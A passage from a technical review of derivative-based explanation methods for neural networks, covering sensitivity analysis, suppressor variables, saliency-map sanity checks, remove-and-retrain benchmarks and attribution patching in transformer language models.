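Olden's score is 1 − 1 = 0 for x1 and 0.1 for x2, even though moving x1 from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 1.29 and moving x2 from 0 to 2 raises it by only 0.20. If the data are symmetrical around zero, the mean derivative for x1 is also zero, as it was for X1 in the NeuralSens example, but the root-mean-square sensitivity is not zero.

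An experiment from before the dispute points the same way. Tsaih, Lin and Lin (2000), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Neural Networks*, trained a network on 400 cases from a formula that is linear in w and curved in x, y and z. They computed both the derivatives and a score from the weights alone, which is Olden's score divided by the total over all inputs. The derivatives in the third column are also shares of a total, so only their order and signs are comparable with the true values:

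| Input | True mean derivative | Network's mean derivative (share) | Score from weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.333 | 0.214 | 0.424 |
| x | 0.011 | 0.002 | −0.106 |
| y | 0.597 | 0.351 | 0.411 |
| z | 0.048 | 0.049 | −0.058 |

The derivatives put the inputs in the right order with the right signs. The weights put w ahead of y and gave x and z the wrong sign. A single network can't overturn Olden and colleagues' result, but this one suggests that their result depends on the kind of data.

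The choice between signed and unsigned summaries may explain much of the dispute. When Pizarroso and colleagues applied NeuralSens to a network that identifies iris species, the mean derivatives for one species resembled Olden's scores and the root-mean-square sensitivities resembled Garson's. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007), an ecological study, used simulated data to check a different method that randomises one input at a time and measures the loss of predictive ability. Ranking inputs by that loss can also give a different order from ranking them by slope.

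### Retraining on the same data

Pizarroso and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on the same data would have the same derivatives. They used their simulated formula, Y = X1² − 0.5 X2 + 0.1ε, and included an input, X3, that has no effect on Y. They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights for each of three sizes: 1, 10 and 20 hidden units. For each size, they plotted the average, lowest and highest value of the mean, standard deviation and root-mean-square of the derivatives. Once the networks had enough hidden units to predict well, the spread across networks was negligible compared with the values.

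A network with one hidden unit can't fit this formula, because the output of an S-shaped unit can only rise or only fall as X1 increases, and X1² is U-shaped. Depending on its starting weights, the network may fit the rising side of the U, which makes its mean derivative for X1 positive, or the falling side, which makes it negative.

Pizarroso and colleagues conclude from this experiment and earlier work that if a network predicts precisely enough, "the derivatives will be the same regardless of the training conditions". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its three inputs are independent, the true function is smooth, and the noise makes up less than half a per cent of the variance of Y. If two inputs were always equal, retrained networks could make identical predictions with different derivatives. The experiment also compared only summaries over the whole dataset, which can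 hide errors at single points.

Individual derivatives can be accurate when the fit is extremely good. Kiran and Naik, who applied the complex-step method to trained networks, also generated three datasets of 2,000 cases from smooth formulas with three or four inputs. Their networks had two small hidden layers with softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU, and an average squared error below 0.000001. The derivatives agreed closely with the true ones at all 2,000 points. Derivatives with respect to a fourth input that was pure noise scattered around the true value of zero.

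The largest errors occurred at values such as x1 = 1 and x3 = −1, apparently the ends of the range from which Kiran and Naik drew their data. In their four-variable test, Tsaih and colleagues drew y from the range −0.5 to 0.5, and the network's derivative with respect to y was also inaccurate near the ends, below −0.4 and above 0.4. At the end of a range, the network has data on only one side, so its slope can be wrong there without adding much to the training error.

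Kiran and Naik also tried a classification task in which a point's class depended on whether it lay inside a cylinder. The position along the cylinder's axis was irrelevant, and of the three inputs it had the smallest sum of absolute derivatives. A network retrained without it was just as accurate. This is about the easiest test of a ranking method, because the input was completely irrelevant and independent of the others.

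### Option prices

The main experiment of Tsaih and colleagues used the Black–Scholes formula, which calculates the value of a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike price) by a certain date. The formula's inputs are the share price, the strike price, the interest rate, the time left and the volatility, a measure of how much the share price fluctuates. Its derivatives are known exactly, and traders use them to manage risk.

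They trained networks on 400 random options and tested them on 1,000, separately for "in-the-money" options, whose share price is above the strike price, and "out-of-the-money" options, whose share price is below it. One kind of network had four hidden units and another had 12. A third kind chose its own number, about 12 on average. They trained each kind 20 times and expressed each derivative as a signed share of the total over all inputs. These are the averages for in-the-money options, with the standard deviation over the training cases in brackets:

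| Input | True value | Four hidden units | Self-chosen number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 0.455 (0.031) | 0.460 (0.00001) | 0.452 (0.119) |
| Strike price | −0.392 (0.055) | −0.392 (0.00002) | −0.375 (0.132) |
| Interest rate | 0.080 (0.034) | 0.076 (0.00001) | 0.003 (0.108) |
| Time left | 0.028 (0.028) | 0.030 (0.00001) | 0.035 (0.056) |
| Volatility | 0.039 (0.037) | 0.044 (0.00001) | 0.052 (0.043) |

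The true values must have been rescaled too, because the raw derivative with respect to the share price is above 0.5 for every in-the-money option. The comparison therefore tests the relative sizes of the derivatives.

The four-unit networks had nearly correct averages, but their derivatives hardly varied between options. For the time left, the true standard deviation is about as large as the mean, so the average is a poor estimate for any one option. The hidden units probably stayed on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, where their slopes are almost constant. The score from the weights alone matched the average derivative to within 0.0001 for every input, which supports this explanation. These networks had in effect learned one weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a single curve. Tsaih and colleagues suggest instead that the output unit was saturated, but that can't be the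 reason, because the output unit's slope multiplies every input's derivative equally and so cancels from the shares.

The networks whose size was set automatically did produce varying derivatives, and Tsaih and colleagues judged that these networks had learned the inputs' characteristics better. But for in-the-money options the derivatives varied too much. The standard deviation of the derivative with respect to the share price was almost four times the true value. The average derivative with respect to the interest rate was also close to zero instead of 0.080.

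For out-of-the-money options, all three kinds of network underestimated the effect of the interest rate, with averages of 0.053, 0.066 and 0.030 against a true value of 0.120. The effect is small compared with the networks' prediction errors, which helps to explain why. For example, an option with a share price of 50, a strike price of 60, a volatility of 0.5 and 0.6 years left is worth about 5. Raising the interest rate from 4% to 9%, the whole range in the data, adds about 0.5, or 10%. The networks' average error on out-of-the-money options was between 12% and 18%, so a network could miss much of the effect without predicting noticeably worse.

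The share price and the strike price were easier to separate than their correlation of about 0.96 suggests. The correlation was this high because Tsaih and colleagues kept the ratio of the two prices between 1 and 1.3 for in-the-money options. But an option's value depends strongly on the gap between the prices, and the training values contained no noise, so small differences between the inputs were still informative.

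### One formula, several rankings

Even with the exact derivatives, different measures can rank the inputs differently. Pizarroso and colleagues also compared alpha-curves with SHAP and permutation importance on their cube-root formula:

Y = X1² + 2 X2 + 0.1 ∛X3.

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one input's values between cases. Since the derivatives and SHAP values came from the formula itself, the test says nothing about errors in a trained network. For normally distributed inputs, the formula implies these values:

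| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 1.60 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.97 | 1.60 | 0.09 |
| Increase in squared error after shuffling | 4 | 8 | 0.016 |
| Largest absolute derivative in 50,000 cases | about 9 | 2 | about 50 |

The first three measures rank X3 far behind, and the last ranks it first. Pizarroso and colleagues count this as a success for alpha-curves, because SHAP and permutation importance did not reveal the steep slope near X3 = 0. But X3's share of the variance is tiny, so the low scores correctly reflect how much X3 changes the output. The largest derivative is useful for other purposes, such as finding where a very small measurement error would have a disproportionate effect.

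### An input that cancels noise

In the simulations so far, an input with no relation to the outcome had a true slope of zero. This isn't always so. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example with two inputs:

x1 = signal + noise, and x2 = noise.

The target is the signal, which is −1 or 1, and the noise is independent of it. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly, and its derivatives are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. Yet x2 is unrelated to the target, so guesses based on x2 alone would be right half the time. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another input.

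The model needs x2 because, if the noise is normal with a variance of 1, the best rule based on x1 alone is right in 84% of cases, compared with 100% for both inputs together. The derivative with respect to x2 is −1, which correctly describes how the prediction changes if x2 changes while x1 stays the same. It also matches a pattern in the data, since among cases with the same x1, those with more noise must have less signal.

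*cc-Shapley* (2026) connects this pattern with collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, as the signal and the noise both influence x1 here. Comparing only cases with the same value of the collider makes its two unrelated causes appear related. A derivative makes that kind of comparison because it holds all the other inputs fixed.

If the source of the noise grew stronger, both inputs would rise by the same amount, and the prediction would change by 1 − 1 = 0. The derivative doesn't describe this case. The network's weights are the same either way, so an analyst has to know how the inputs arise to choose between the two calculations.

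*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker by 10 units and is equally common in both sexes, but healthy men have a level of 20 and healthy women 15. An accurate model subtracts 5 from a man's reading, so its slope for being male is negative. A doctor who saw this slope might wrongly conclude that men are less likely to have the disease.

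A suppressor can have a steeper slope than the informative input. In the 2023 paper's general model, the noise in the informative input x1 and the suppressor x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. In the best classifier, the slope for x2 is −c s1/s2 times the slope for x1. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in one of the paper's illustrations, and a correlation of 0.8, the two slopes are almost equal in size. If the inputs are standardised, the suppressor's slope is still 0.53 times the size of the informative input's.

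Testing the model directly also gives the suppressor, x2, some importance. In the two-input example with a noise variance of 1, shuffling x2 between cases raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x1 raises it to 4. Wilming and colleagues prove that permutation importance and a test that removes one input at a time both give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated.

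They contrast these methods with the "pattern", which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 for linear models. The pattern is the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the two-input example it is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so it correctly shows that x2 is unrelated to the target. But it can't show which inputs the model uses, because a third input with a weight of zero would still get a nonzero score if it were correlated with the signal.

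### Benchmarks with suppressors

Wilming and colleagues (2021) turned this example into a benchmark. They generated images of two classes by adding a class-dependent pattern, a distracting pattern unrelated to the class, and random noise. They trained linear classifiers on these images and checked whether the pixels each explanation method highlighted were statistically related to the class. Most of the methods, including SHAP and permutation importance, failed to distinguish the relevant pixels from the suppressors. The derivatives of a linear classifier are its weights, so plain gradients have the same fault.

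*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the approach to non-linear problems. Its images contain a tetromino, a shape made of four squares as in Tetris, against a noisy background. The position of the shape determines which pixels count as important. One version smooths the background noise, so neighbouring pixels share some of it. A network can then use a background pixel next to the shape to help subtract the noise from the shape's own pixels, which makes that background pixel a suppressor.

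The newest papers study possible remedies. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a version of XAI-TRIS with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, together with brain scans that contain artificial lesions. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between inputs. In some of its images, the shape is multiplied with the background instead of added to it. In the paper, suppressors are expected to mislead explanation methods in these non-linear cases too.

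In the two-input example with a noise variance of 1, symmetrical whitening, which keeps the new inputs as close as possible to the old ones, changes the model's slopes from 1 and −1 to 0.89 and −0.45. The suppressor's slope is now half the size of the other one, but it isn't zero. Each new input is also a mixture of the old ones, which makes its slope harder to interpret.

A gradient can score poorly on these benchmarks and still describe the network correctly. Wilming and colleagues distinguish between inputs that influence a model's decision and inputs that are statistically related to the target. In the two-input example, both inputs influence the decision, but only x1 is related to the target. The benchmarks score methods on finding inputs related to the target, while a derivative measures an input's influence on the decision. The objection is therefore to treating a large derivative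 as evidence that the input is related to the target.

Their criterion, that an input can be important only if it is related to the target on its own, also has exceptions. Suppose x1 and x2 are independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Each input alone is unrelated to the target, so neither would count as important, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* notes more generally that interactions can create information that no single variable contains. The criterion also accepts some inputs that users would want to reject, such as a watermark that happens to appear mostly on photographs of one class.

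### From small problems to larger ones

A single simulated counterexample can refute a general claim, as the suppressor example does for the claim that irrelevant inputs have zero slopes. A favourable result is harder to generalise because it depends on the simulated conditions. Most of the accurate derivatives above came from simulations with three to five inputs, smooth formulas, and little or no noise.

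The number of inputs matters partly because slopes are least reliable at the ends of an input's range. If three independent inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, 27% of cases have at least one input in the lowest or highest 5% of its range. With 100 inputs, more than 99.99% of cases do. Almost every case would then have at least one slope that the data constrain poorly, even if most of its other slopes were accurate.

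Real inputs are also correlated in ways that a simple random generator doesn't reproduce. An analyst can keep these correlations by using the real inputs and calculating a new outcome from a known formula, with as much noise added as the real outcome seems to contain. Training the same kind of network several times on these data shows which slopes it can recover from such inputs, provided the formula is about as complicated as the real relationship. The brain scans with artificial lesions apply a similar idea to images, with the planted lesion as the known answer.

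## Tests on image networks

A photograph can supply a network with 150,000 inputs, and nobody knows what the derivative of the network's output with respect to any of them should be. Researchers usually display these derivatives as a picture, which they test indirectly by changing the network or the photograph and checking whether the picture changes as it should.

### Saliency maps

An image classifier computes a score for each class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A saliency map shows how strongly one class's score, or its probability, responds to changes in each pixel.

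*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) differentiates the class probability with respect to the inputs. The method works with any classifier, because if a classifier gives only labels, a smooth model can be fitted to its labels and differentiated instead. On measurements of iris flowers, the derivatives indicated that smaller petals distinguish one species from *Iris versicolor* and larger petals distinguish another. A single importance score for petal size would not show this difference.

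Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. They differentiated the score instead of the probability. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values.

The researchers expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this in an object-location contest. Their program took the 5% of pixels with the largest derivatives as samples of the object and the 30% with the smallest as samples of the background, then used colour to find the object's outline. Its error rate was 46.4%, without training on marked object positions. The winner and the researchers' own entry from the previous year had both trained on marked positions, and their error rates were 29.9% and 50.0%.

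The derivatives therefore contain information about where objects are, although the colour step also helped locate them. A map that locates the object does not necessarily explain the network's decision. If a network recognises gazelles by the grass around them, an accurate map should highlight the grass.

### Why the maps look noisy

Raw saliency maps are full of bright specks that seem unrelated to the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. The network may really depend on those pixels, or its derivatives may fluctuate over tiny distances. To look for fluctuations, they moved gradually from one image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along this path correctly, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel's colours changed considerably.

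In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found a reason to expect such fluctuations in deep ReLU networks. They built untrained networks with one input and 200 units per layer and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives resembled white noise, a sequence of unrelated random values.

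Their explanation depends on which units are active, meaning those with a positive weighted sum. A typical input activates half the units in each layer, so the initial weights must be large enough to make up for the inactive half by doubling the average squared derivative. Only a quarter of the units are active for both of two typical inputs, so each layer halves the correlation between the two inputs' derivatives (2 × ¼ = ½). After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

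Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, are much less affected. With suitable scaling, the predicted correlation after 100 layers is still 0.7. The analysis covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Their result makes noisy maps unsurprising, but it doesn't measure how much of the noise in a trained network's map comes from this effect.

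### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image:

smoothed map = (M(x + e_1) + … + M(x + e_n))/n,

where M is the ordinary map and e_1 to e_n are random noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than raw derivatives or integrated gradients. This evidence is entirely visual, as they acknowledge.

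The smoothed map describes the network's average response to noisy copies of an image, some of which are not possible images. If black is 0, for example, about half the copies of a black pixel have a negative value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible values add noise of their own, and puts its share at up to 12.6%.

### Randomising the weights

A map that looks convincing may have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output end, and comparing the maps before and after. They used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

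| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain derivatives | Differentiates the class score with respect to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses derivatives with respect to a late layer to make a coarse map | Map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply derivatives by pixel values or their distance from a baseline | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
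| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The object stays visible in the third row because the result is multiplied by the pixel values. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between their absolute values remained substantial. A person comparing the pictures by eye could easily miss the change.

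In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their plain derivatives and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that applies one small filter at every position, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. The derivative with respect to a pixel depends only on the filter and which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so the derivative is constant. It changes at an edge because the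 units' states differ there, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

Passing the randomisation test proves only that a map depends on the weights. A program that displayed random noise seeded by the weights would pass too. Plain derivatives would almost certainly pass, because they are sums of products of weights and activation slopes. Adebayo and colleagues present the test as a way to rule methods out, but other researchers have since drawn stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change when the weights are random and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which doesn't follow from the test.

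Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of trained and random networks may both highlight it because nothing else is there. The paper used images with two objects and trained separate networks to identify one or the other. Plain derivatives and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

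The test may also favour noisy methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its derivatives. Noise lowers the correlation between two maps even when both contain the same pattern. If the noise in each map is independent and has nine times the pattern's variance, the correlation is 0.1.

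### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map finds the important pixels, removing them should make the network less accurate. However, images full of grey gaps are unlike those used in training, so the network's accuracy may fall whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way were 63.53% accurate.

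Hooker and colleagues' test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), removes the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch. A larger fall in accuracy gives the method a better score. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each combination.

Plain derivatives, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level of removal. They did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Two variants of it did far better than random choice. One squares the derivatives before averaging them, and the other uses their variance.

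The poor result for plain derivatives may partly reflect how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. Squaring the derivatives, without averaging, made them slightly better than random choice. Squaring would not change a ranking by absolute value, so the improvement suggests that the original ranking used signed derivatives and put pixels with large negative values last. Simonyan and colleagues had ranked pixels by absolute value.

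ROAR also measures the accuracy of new networks, not the network that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score is therefore a better measure of which features matter in the dataset than of which ones matter to the original network. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. They accept that unchanged accuracy is ambiguous, because the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

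Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually contain much of the same information, so the shape of the removed area matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the pixels from photographs of birds, using no information about a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle.

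Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several methods before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later version of the test intended to reduce such problems. Some of the differences were small. The maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results.

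This bias may explain much of the success of the squared variant of SmoothGrad, which tended to remove whole objects. It can't explain why plain derivatives did worse than randomly scattered pixels, since those are about as far from a solid block as possible. Another possible cause is that the positions of the missing pixels reveal the image's class. If the grey pixels trace a bird's outline, a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. ROAD's designers had identified this problem, according to Song and colleagues.

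### Altering the image

A map can change completely between two images that look the same, as the ripple from the section on mathematics illustrates. With n = 100, moving x by 0.0003 can reverse the slope of (1/n) sin(n²x) from 100 to −100 while leaving its value almost unchanged.

In 2019, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. each searched for small image changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) cites both among studies in which nearly identical images can have arbitrarily different explanations. An attacker can search for such a change by differentiating the explanation map with respect to the pixels and adjusting them step by step, with a penalty for changing the prediction. Because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero, this search needs a smooth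 substitute for ReLU.

Both maps can be correct, since each gives the derivatives at its own image. The attack succeeds because those derivatives describe the network's behaviour only very close to that image. A single map is therefore weak evidence of how a network treats images of that kind, for example in an audit where someone else supplies the images. Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to change the average derivative over the region around the image.

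### Altering the network

An attacker can also change the network instead of the image. Heo and colleagues showed this experimentally in 2019, and Srinivas and Fleuret later explained mathematically why it is possible. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it adds the derivatives of g to those of every score, and g can be any function.

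Suppose a network has two classes and one pixel x, with a score of 2x for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Adding −5x to both scores gives a second network with scores of −3x and −5x. In both networks, the probability of "cat" is 0.88 at x = 1 and rises as x increases. But the derivative of the cat score has changed from 2 to −3, so a saliency map based on that score would give the pixel the wrong sign and a different strength in the second network.

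Baehrens and colleagues' original definition avoids the problem because it differentiates the probability. But the probability saturates, which can make its derivative very small. With two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between the scores. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.105 when p is 0.88 but about 0.00005 when one score is 10 higher than the other. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate such small derivatives.

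The derivative of the difference between two scores also removes g, without the shrinking factor. The resulting map explains why the network scores one class above another, so an analyst has to choose the rival class, from 999 possibilities if there are 1,000 classes. Subtracting the average of all the scores avoids this choice, but it compares the class mostly with irrelevant ones.

In ordinary training, the function common to all class scores isn't completely arbitrary. The derivatives of the usual classification loss with respect to the scores add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the final layer's weights over all classes. The usual penalty on squared weights shrinks this average towards zero. The average score then hardly depends on the image, so the raw score gives almost the same map as the score minus the average. An analyst who didn't train the network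 can't rely on this and should subtract the average.

Even then, a ripple can alter the derivatives while barely changing the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret use this argument to show that derivatives of the loss are unreliable too.

### Networks with clearer maps

Researchers have repeatedly found that adversarially trained networks produce clearer saliency maps. These networks learn from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes, which makes them less sensitive to small changes in the input. The finding suggests that some of the noise in saliency maps comes from how networks are usually trained, and that derivatives can be more useful in networks with smoother functions.

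Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a clear map reflects what the network has learned about what each class looks like. The exponential of a class score can serve as a rough measure of how typical an image is of that class, so the derivatives of the score point towards more typical images. To test this, they trained four networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One training method, score matching, pushes the scores towards being a realistic measure of typicality, another pushes them the opposite way, and a third penalises large derivatives.

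They then started from random images and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise a class score. They tested whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class in the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on derivatives | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

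The two networks with the most recognisable generated images also had the clearest maps. But the simple penalty worked better than score matching, so smoothness may matter more than realism. In the ordinary network, adding noise to a photograph raised the class score on average, whereas it would lower a measure of realism.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps to find the least important pixels, replaced these with the image's average colour, and measured how well the ordinary network then performed. Maps from the two smoother networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own maps did. A clear map may therefore predict the effect of removing pixels because it shows where the object is, even if it comes from another network. Replacing a network already in use with a smoother one doesn't explain the original, because the new derivatives describe the new network.

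### Studies with human users

Recent studies have also asked people to judge the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed plain derivative maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, covering 20 images and three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one that combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification, without knowing which network had produced the map.

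These ratings measure how convincing a map is, but a convincing map can be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake integrated-gradients maps from a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate explanations. Such maps do harm if they lead the analyst to trust the network more.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) set a task with a correct answer. It showed 31 maps to each of 200 people from 21 countries and asked them which class the model was focusing on, without showing them the text prompt behind the map. Every image contained at least two different objects. This tests whether a map makes its target clear, but a method that simply outlined the object named in the prompt would do very well, whatever the model had used to recognise it.

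Neither task requires participants to predict how a network will respond to an altered image or to find a fault in the network. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels would suit a test of fault-finding. If maps help with debugging, people who see only the images and maps should tell these networks from properly trained ones more often than by chance.

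## Interventions inside language models

Researchers who study language models can compare derivatives with a direct measurement, whereas nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph. They take an internal value from the model's run on one sentence, insert it into the run on a slightly different sentence, and record how the output changes. Several papers have tested how accurately a derivative predicts this change.

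### Parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. First, attention heads move information between tokens. To update a token, a head scores that token and each earlier one by combining a query vector from the token being updated with a key vector from the token being scored. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of information from the tokens. Then a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size before each part uses it. After the last layer, the model computes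 a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a task called indirect object identification. The original prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct next word is "John". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

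Activation patching runs the model on two prompts and stores its internal values. It then repeats one run with a single value replaced by its counterpart from the other run. The effect of that value is the resulting change in a metric of the model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the procedure, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

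Patching each value takes a separate run. The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching all of them would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024).

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. If a is the value in the original run, a′ its value in the other run and M the metric, then

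estimated effect = (a′ − a)(dM/da).

For a vector, the researcher multiplies each element's change by its derivative and adds up the products. This takes only three passes for all the model's components: one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the values, and one backward pass to get the derivatives. Nanda calculated that, on a 100-token prompt, this would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for every attention head and token position in GPT-2 XL.

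If the replacement value is zero, the formula becomes −a(dM/da), which is gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to an internal value. When M is the loss, this is the estimate Mozer and Smolensky used for how much the loss changes when a hidden unit is removed.

### Saturated attention

The estimate can fail badly when a head gives almost all its attention to one token. If only one attention score changes, softmax reduces to the logistic function of that score, apart from a constant shift. Suppose the score is 8, so the attention weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.000335. Patching lowers the score to 0, and the weight falls to 0.50:

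true change = 0.5000 − 0.9997 = −0.50

estimated change = −8 × 0.000335 = −0.003

The estimate is less than 1% of the true change, so a researcher who ranked components by it would probably overlook this one. In the opposite direction, from 0 to 8, the slope at the start is 0.25, so the estimate is +2.00, four times too large. The estimate therefore depends on which of the two runs the researcher differentiates.

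Overestimating a component's effect does less harm than underestimating it if the researcher then tests the highest-scoring components by activation patching. This exposes false positives, but the researcher never tests components that score near zero. Both Nanda and Kramár et al. recommend attribution patching as a first filter before activation patching.

### Agreement with direct patching

In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found good agreement for the outputs of attention heads, their queries and keys, and most whole layers, but poor agreement for the complete residual stream and the first MLP. A patch to the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed about a token so far, a much larger change than replacing one head's output.

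Nanda also blamed layer normalisation. For example, suppose a model rescales a vector of two numbers to length 1, and the metric is the first number after rescaling. At (1, 0), both derivatives are zero because lengthening the vector has no effect after rescaling, and slightly changing the second number hardly affects the metric. The estimated change is therefore zero for any patch, but patching (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The estimate is nearly right for a small patch from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which lowers the metric by only 0.005.

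*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this explanation by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 Small and fine-tuning the model to work without it. Attribution patching of the residual stream did not become more accurate. The remaining non-linearities, in attention and the MLPs, may be enough to make the estimate inaccurate for such large patches.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. They compared its estimates with the results of direct patching in a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. The two were weakly correlated (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large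 as they are.

The regression slope alone doesn't support this inference. In ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here the slope is 0.531 and the correlation is 0.52, so the estimated and measured effects varied by almost the same amount, and random disagreement alone could have produced the low slope. Syed and colleagues have better evidence for a few outlying edges. When they moved these edges gradually from the original value to the patched one, the effect flattened along the way, so the initial derivative does overestimate the effect of patching them.

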